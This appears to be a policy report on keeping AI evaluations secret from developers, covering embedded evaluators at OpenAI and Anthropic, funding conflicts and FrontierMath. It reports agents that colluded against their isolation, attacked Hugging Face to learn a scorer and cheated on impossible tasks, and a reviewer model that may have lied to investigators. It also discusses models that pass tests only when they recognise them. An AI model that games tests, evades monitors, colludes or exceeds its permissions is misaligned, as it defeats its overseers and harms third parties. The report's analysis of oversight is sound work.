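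A test that deliberately allows internet access is harder to supervise this way, because the monitor has to judge whether each action is permitted. The evaluator could appoint an independent monitor who knows the task and can stop the test. The developer would then have to trust that person, much as the evaluator has to trust a developer that promises not to read the prompts.

### Hiding the questions and publishing the design

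Truong and colleagues' compromise is to keep a test's content private and make its design public. None of the AI tests they examine does this fully. They compare the SAT with three of them, among others:

| Test | What outsiders can't see | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | The questions in current use | The specifications, the reasons for them, and studies of how well scores predict grades | It tests people, who can't copy a whole test as a computer can |
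| Scale AI's SEAL | The datasets and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and a general account of the method | Outsiders can't reproduce the scores, and Scale AI also supplies training data |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' future prompts | Logs, votes and the rating formula | Developers can aim for whatever the known formula rewards |
| Stanford's HELM | Certain medical items that contain patient data | Other prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring code | Developers can train on the test |

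The SAT comes closest to the compromise. Specialists also monitor how each question performs and whether scores are fair to different groups. Scale AI's SEAL protects its questions well and excludes models that may have seen them through an API. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of its design low to moderate in their comparison, but elsewhere they credit Scale AI with sharing its method openly.

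Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users every day, so memorising old ones helps less. However, its method for turning votes into ratings is public, and Truong and colleagues count that as content that should be private. Developers could also choose among private variants of their models, regardless of the prompts. HELM goes furthest towards openness. Its public version covered 42 scenarios and 7 kinds of measurement, and anyone can check how a model earned its score, but developers can also get all the test material.

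The comparison with the SAT only partly supports the compromise of keeping the questions secret but publishing a description of the test. It shows that people will trust a test with secret questions if they know enough about how it works, but the SAT also has a long history and a large body of research behind it. Publishing a description won't by itself earn a newer AI test the same trust.

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI kept most of the problems private and published sample problems, its review method and its estimated error rate. This is close to the compromise Truong and colleagues recommend, yet the errors survived because they were in the private part. A public design therefore has to include evidence that someone has checked the private content, such as who reviewed the items, how many they worked through independently and what they found.

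The evaluator can also check for errors by studying each item, as the SAT's makers do with each question. If the strongest models keep failing an item that weaker ones pass, or if several models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. The evaluator can look for these patterns without showing anyone the items. Publishing every model's result on every item would let outsiders look too, but it would also help developers work out the answer key.

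### Tests for concealed behaviour

The compromise is hardest to apply when a test is meant to detect behaviour that a model might hide, because a model that can recognise the test situation can pass by behaving well only in that situation. By contrast, students who know that an exam covers algebra still have to learn algebra to pass.

Anthropic says that its audits before release didn't warn it of misconduct as serious as the 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no solution within the permitted limits, so a model must either give up or break the rules. Publishing this description helps outsiders judge whether Anthropic is testing for the right thing. But other developers can now train their models on similar exercises, and later models may read about the exercise in their training data.

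Such training is welcome if the model learns to stop whenever it can't finish a task within the rules. But the model may learn only to recognise impossible hacking exercises. The training then does harm, because the model will pass the test and may still break the rules elsewhere, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone which it has learned.

An evaluator could therefore publish less about these tests than about tests of ability. It could say that it checks whether models exceed their permissions under pressure, and report how often the test catches models that researchers have trained to do so. It would keep secret the scenarios, the clues that make them convincing and the signs it looks for. Bucknall and colleagues similarly support more secrecy for tests that involve national security and more openness in less sensitive fields.

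The evaluator could also leave some choices open until the test begins. Truong and colleagues cite Bernheim and Whinston (1998), economists who showed that when one side of a contract can't verify everything the other does, it is often best to leave even some verifiable terms unspecified. A developer may guess a hidden pass mark or learn it from a leak, but it can't discover one the evaluator hasn't chosen yet. The drawback is that the evaluator could then set the pass mark after seeing the results, so it would need an outside witness or a rule for choosing.

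Evaluators could measure how much a published description gives away by writing two sets of scenarios in which current models misbehave equally often, then describing one set publicly and keeping the other secret. If later models behaved well in the described set but badly in the secret one, the description gave away too much.

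## What happens to secrecy when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises or in its computer systems for days or months. It can examine things it couldn't see through an API, such as training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), internal documents, and logs of the model's work for the company's own staff. It can also question the people who built the model. But it usually has to work on the developer's machines, where the developer can record which files it opens and what it searches for.

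Working inside the company does not protect a set of 500 secret test items, because they are as exposed when typed into a company laptop as when sent through the API. But an embedded evaluator may need secret items less, because it can study logs of what the model has already done. Later training can't change the behaviour recorded in those logs, and there was no test for the model to recognise while it was doing ordinary work. The developer can still mislead the evaluator by choosing which logs to hand over.

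An embedded evaluator could also check some promises that outsiders have to take on trust. If it had tested the model under zero data retention, it could search the developer's logs for its own prompts. It could also compare the version it tested with the one customers receive.

The evaluator could also search the training data for its test items, although each search would show the developer an item. To limit this exposure, it could search for a random 20 of the 500 items and then retire those 20. The chance that the sample would contain no leaked items would be about 0.3 per cent if 125 of the 500 had leaked, and about 35 per cent if only 25 had.

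### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example is an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the investigation's findings and methods. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took part under a contract with METR.

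The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A model may therefore try to discover a hidden scoring rule even if its developer doesn't.

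The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover similar behaviour during training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response.

The investigators couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for it. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps in two successive draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back each time. On the third visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts.

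The investigators then checked for missing transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. When OpenAI handed over the transcripts, it couldn't have known which messages they would draw. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, so the check couldn't have revealed an agent missing from both.

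Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators' questions and the instructions for the classifiers that searched for deception therefore went to OpenAI's computers. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that they can't rule out that it lied to them.

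The investigators could have kept their questions private by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its premises.

METR published a list of what such an investigation needs the day before this one started. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data with classifiers. At OpenAI, the investigators received over a thousand transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

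### What an evaluator can hide inside the building

An embedded evaluator can't easily hide its general question from the developer, because it has to negotiate access to whatever it needs to answer that question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's safety. If an evaluation starts from the developer's own claims, the developer knows the main hypothesis before the evaluator arrives.

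The evaluator can keep a narrower suspicion to itself. Suppose it suspects that a model breaks rules more often when a task seems impossible. Asking only for logs of failed tasks would reveal that suspicion. Asking for all the logs from one month and sorting them later reveals much less, though the developer may still see the sorting. Questions to staff can also reveal a suspicion.

The evaluator's choice of samples has to stay secret only until the developer has handed over the whole collection of records. After that, the developer can watch the evaluator draw the sample but cannot influence the result unless the developer can still alter the records. The evaluator should therefore take a fixed copy of the collection first, then sample from it at random.

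Assessing a system as it stood on a fixed date can help in a similar way. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI was expanding the system during their visit, but that the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI's later changes therefore couldn't improve the result.

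Scoring is harder to hide, because a rubric or classifier stored on the developer's device is within the developer's reach. In the monitoring review, both researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. The developer's access hardly matters when the evaluator is scoring old logs, but it could spoil the next assessment. A developer that knows which classifier the evaluator uses to find deceptive reasoning could train its next model until the classifier flags nothing. That model might have stopped deceiving people, or it might have learned to deceive them in words the classifier misses.

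The developer also usually learns the conclusions before the public does, because it checks the draft for confidential information. At OpenAI this helped the investigators, since their early drafts led to better data. It also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the text, and Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to its comments. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

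An evaluator that also has a secret test can keep it outside the company. Its embedded staff could check which model version the company serves and how the company handles evaluators' prompts, while colleagues elsewhere run the 500 items through an enclave or the API. Embedded staff who have never seen the items can't reveal them by accident.

### The pledges of September

Evaluators had worked inside AI companies before the Hugging Face incident. In March, for example, METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Such projects were short, and each had its own terms.

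In September both companies made broader promises. Reuters reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 12 September OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics later used that phrase to judge OpenAI's agreements.

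Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic hadn't yet settled what Faculty would be able to see or how it would report its findings.

Until then, developers had usually kept a good deal of control over publication. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

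The Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement. For the monitoring review, by contrast, OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

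### The negotiations of October

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its anonymous sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals.

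One of the sources said the companies and evaluators had discussed two precautions. The developer's employees might observe embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might have to stay away from the other companies during that time.

An observer would protect the developer's secrets but expose the evaluator's. Someone in the room could see which transcripts the team reads closely, which it skips and what makes it change direction. Developers can learn some of this from computer records, but an observer would also hear the reasons. The observer might also discourage employees from speaking freely. Keeping an evaluator away from other companies would expose less of its methods, but would make it harder to examine two developers at the same time and in the same way.

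Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

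### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

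Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dismissed researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from its work with METR.

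OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the breach went beyond what the three had described in their letter. OpenAI also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

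*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three say they never received the details. Both sides' accounts, though, involve contact with outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three, other employees could become cautious about talking to evaluators, because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to mention problems it wouldn't have thought to look for.

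### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions.

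Outside those exceptions, employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

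These terms are close to the September pledge, but in October they applied only to METR. Anthropic has three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only evaluators at the highest level also get access like an employee's. Anthropic decides which evaluators move up.

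The exceptions also limit what an embedded evaluator can verify. If an evaluator wanted to find its own API prompts in Anthropic's logs, it would be looking for customer data, so Anthropic would have to grant it access to the logs for its own account.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If he is right, METR will have to examine a sample of Anthropic's work, and how it chooses that sample will matter more than how many files it can open.

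### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needed. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main terms from the announcements:

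| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI provides | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
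| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

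Secrecy can matter differently for different parts of one assessment, as in Apollo's work. Apollo is to examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo can check the claim about internal use against existing logs, so OpenAI gains little from knowing the method as long as the logs are complete. To check the claim about strong tests, Apollo needs new prompts. OpenAI is providing the tools and computing power for Apollo's own experiments, so its computers will receive those prompts unless Apollo uses some protection that neither side has announced. Apollo may not mind if it uses each prompt only once. But if it wants to repeat the tests on OpenAI's next model, it will have to write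 new prompts or trust OpenAI not to train on the old ones.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it (in a company statement, not a signed report from a chip) or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it can't find proof, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the claim.

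The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who told Apollo.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Employees therefore can't report a problem privately through Apollo unless OpenAI has already approved them.

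The agreement with Apollo differs from both METR's proposal and Anthropic's terms:

| | METR's October proposals | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Ideally the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions | Selected material for four agreed claims |
| Conversations with staff | Private interviews | As with a colleague, outside the exceptions | With employees OpenAI has approved; others only after OpenAI is involved |
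| Publication | Prompt | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on what employees say |
| Redactions | Disclosed | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |

METR's agreement with OpenAI is also narrower than METR had asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first assessment covers one training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, subject to the agreed access and resources. It has more freedom than it would with a fixed list of questions, but it can't follow a problem into another model's training.

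### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and none had access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find things the outsiders would otherwise overlook. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, said that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. The newsletter's author complained that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

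OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In a statement to the US radio network NPR, the company said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request statements about things they learn informally.

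The published terms support the critics' main complaint, because a person who can speak only to approved colleagues and can't read the company's messages doesn't have the access an employee has. OpenAI could reasonably start with a limited pilot, but Altman reportedly promised more than that. The assessments may still be useful. For example, METR's access to the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could reveal misbehaviour that no test through an API would find.

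Limiting what evaluators can see also makes them reveal more about what they are investigating. If they have to request each dataset and interview, each request shows the developer what they suspect and gives it time to prepare. An evaluator with broad access to Slack and the code could investigate a suspicion without telling the developer, which would have to search its access records to work out what the suspicion was.

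### Whose secrets the agreements protect

The terms made public by late November 2026 mostly protect the developer's secrets from the public and rivals. They cover trade secrets, customer data, redactions and what employees may disclose. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Evaluators also take precautions to protect the developer. METR (2026) lets its researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices.

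None of the published terms prohibits a developer from reading an evaluator's prompts, searches, scoring code or notes on the developer's machines. Anthropic says that established evaluators control their methods, which means Anthropic doesn't choose them but can still learn what they are. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose their methods. The full contracts are private and may contain stronger protection, although neither company has said so.

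A contract could protect both the evaluator and the developer's security. The developer could let a small security team see the evaluator's activity and forbid that team from sharing it with the people who train models. Anthropic similarly restricted its staff's access to the prompts it retained from Fable 5. The contract could also forbid the developer from training on the evaluator's prompts or against its classifiers. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to comply, though an embedded team with access to the training records could check.

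## Who appoints, pays and protects independent evaluators?

An evaluator that wants to keep its 500 test items secret from the developer has to negotiate for that secrecy, usually with a company that can refuse to work with it. The evaluator's bargaining position depends on who chose it, who pays it, who owns the test and who can deny it access to the model.

| Evaluator | Who chooses | Who pays | Who owns the test | Who can refuse access |
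|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (non-profit) | METR and the developer agree on each project | Donors; developers give free use of their models | METR, for tests it writes | The developer |
| Apollo Research (company with a public mission) | The developer that hires it | The developer, investors and some charities | Set by each contract | The developer |
| Scale AI and Vals AI (companies) | They choose which models to rank | Customers and investors | The company | The developer, before release |
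| ARC Prize (non-profit) | It chooses which models to test | Donors, including developers | ARC Prize | The developer, by refusing zero data retention |
| MLCommons (industry consortium) | It chooses what its benchmarks cover | Members and sponsors | MLCommons | The developer, before release |
| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The institute | The developer, where testing is voluntary |

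Before a model is released, an evaluator needs the developer's consent for any access to it. Once the model is on sale, the evaluator can buy API access like any other customer, but still needs the developer's consent for zero data retention. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when they are appropriate.

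NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) shows how little evaluators can demand from developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Independent evaluators often need at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that lists minimum conditions for an evaluation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

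Short notice also makes secrecy harder. In four days an evaluator would struggle to write and check new items, or to negotiate the use of a secure enclave with the developer's lawyers. It will probably send its existing items through the API, under whatever terms apply.

One advantage of government institutes is that they don't need developers' fees. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. But a government that hopes to attract AI companies has reasons to stay on good terms with them, and an institute that tests by agreement can't insist on access any more than a charity can. The British, American and Singaporean institutes belong, with seven other members, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on shared methods. Its guidance can improve tests, but it can't require developers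 to have their models tested.

### Living on donations

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its risk assessments. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave.

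METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It was previously open to gifts from individual employees, according to an undated forum post by its founder, under the username elizabethbarnes. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding.

Developers still supply access to unreleased models and large amounts of free computing, such as the $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Donors can't easily replace either. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said that this support "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

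The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* show how that relationship could keep unfavourable findings from the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could have left the project without the public finding out. METR wrote a private report on each company before seeking that approval, so a company could have read an unfavourable draft and then withdrawn. The public would have seen only a report on the remaining companies.

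Although METR refused money from the developers, it says that its need for good relations with them affected its offer to let them withdraw silently and its decisions about which redactions to dispute. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the developers. METR stands by its findings, and readers can take these choices into account because it disclosed them.

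### Charging the developer

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, asks its clients to pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives the main rules:

- The fee should match the market value of the work and can't depend on the result.
- Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, or expects to evaluate, outside its contracts with them.
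- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

A fixed fee removes the evaluator's incentive to find a particular result in the current evaluation, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again. A developer that dislikes a report can give the next contract to someone else.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public mission as well as profit. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Charities still pay for part of its research and its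 policy work.

Apollo intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which may include the developers it evaluates. The 2025 rules cover grants, investments and staff shareholdings but don't mention product sales. This omission matters for Apollo's work at OpenAI, where it is assessing whether safeguards would detect a scheming model. An assessor that also sells monitoring tools could gain from finding that a developer's own monitor is weak, or from pleasing a possible customer. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but a rule against testing for a company while selling to it would remove this conflict of interest.

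To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the only such seat on the current three-member board, so the other two directors can outvote him. He told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators.

Other commercial evaluators have similar ties. Scale AI ranks models and also supplies training data, and in June 2025 Meta, itself a developer, bought a 49 per cent stake in it. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, belongs to Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

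### Who owned FrontierMath?

The clearest case of a developer paying for a private test of its own models is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose errors went unnoticed until 2026. Epoch AI wanted difficult, unpublished problems, and these were expensive to produce. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, whose main terms appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

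- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it receives the questions only.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly.

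Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about these terms. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors. They took these precautions against leaks while Epoch AI was giving the problems to a developer.

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, published on 20 December, acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI confirmed this only after the LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement.

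By then OpenAI had tested o3 itself and reported that it solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed the score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until finishing its own evaluation.

#### Two versions of the agreement

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post, but his account differs from Epoch AI's later statement. Besiroglu said the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing who paid for the benchmark and who could see it. Epoch AI later said it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both could be true if the contract let Epoch AI mention a company but not name it. Besiroglu also said some mathematicians heard that an AI company was paying, though not which one, so Epoch AI could have told all of them at least that much.

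The accounts also disagree about the holdout set. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it, and according to the later statement, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So Epoch AI had no finished holdout set to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

#### What the holdout set could show

Epoch AI wanted the holdout set so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems, it might have learned their solutions. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model with a true accuracy of 25 per cent on both sets, the standard error of the difference between its scores is:

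√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points

The gap between scores on the two sets would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant, assuming the sets are equally difficult. A leak that raised the score from 25 to 30 per cent would usually go unnoticed. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 holdout questions, which would then offer no protection.

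Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was a "verbal agreement". Readers of the post urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that this wouldn't reassure him much, because nobody could check whether OpenAI kept the promise and companies can train on data without noticing. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal action if an employee revealed a breach. Promises of zero data retention have the same limits.

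Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it would have an advantage. It could test every experimental model on them and keep the changes that raised the score, while other developers learned their scores only when Epoch AI tested their models. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Besiroglu argued that developers benefit from having an uncontaminated test. That benefit gives OpenAI a good reason to be careful with the problems, but also a reason to want a private copy that its rivals don't have.

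#### What has changed since

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to publish such agreements. On its page for the corrected 2026 version of FrontierMath, it now says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, though the arrangement itself has changed less than the disclosure.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists its work for developers. Its work for OpenAI includes a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned evaluations of models. The page doesn't give the value of these contracts, though Epoch AI says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Epoch AI also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains a little when the industry does well.

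Most of the money Epoch AI reports comes from charity. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is roughly right, Epoch AI could now pay for a similar test from donations and keep ownership of it.

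### ARC Prize's rules for sponsors

ARC Prize also accepts money from developers, but a sponsor doesn't get the test in return.

| | FrontierMath | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | OpenAI paid for 300 problems | Developers may donate money, computing or API credits |
| What the sponsor receives | Ownership, and access to most problems and solutions | No access to unpublished tasks or future designs |
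| Disclosure | After the benchmark's launch; access disclosed later still | All donors on a public page |
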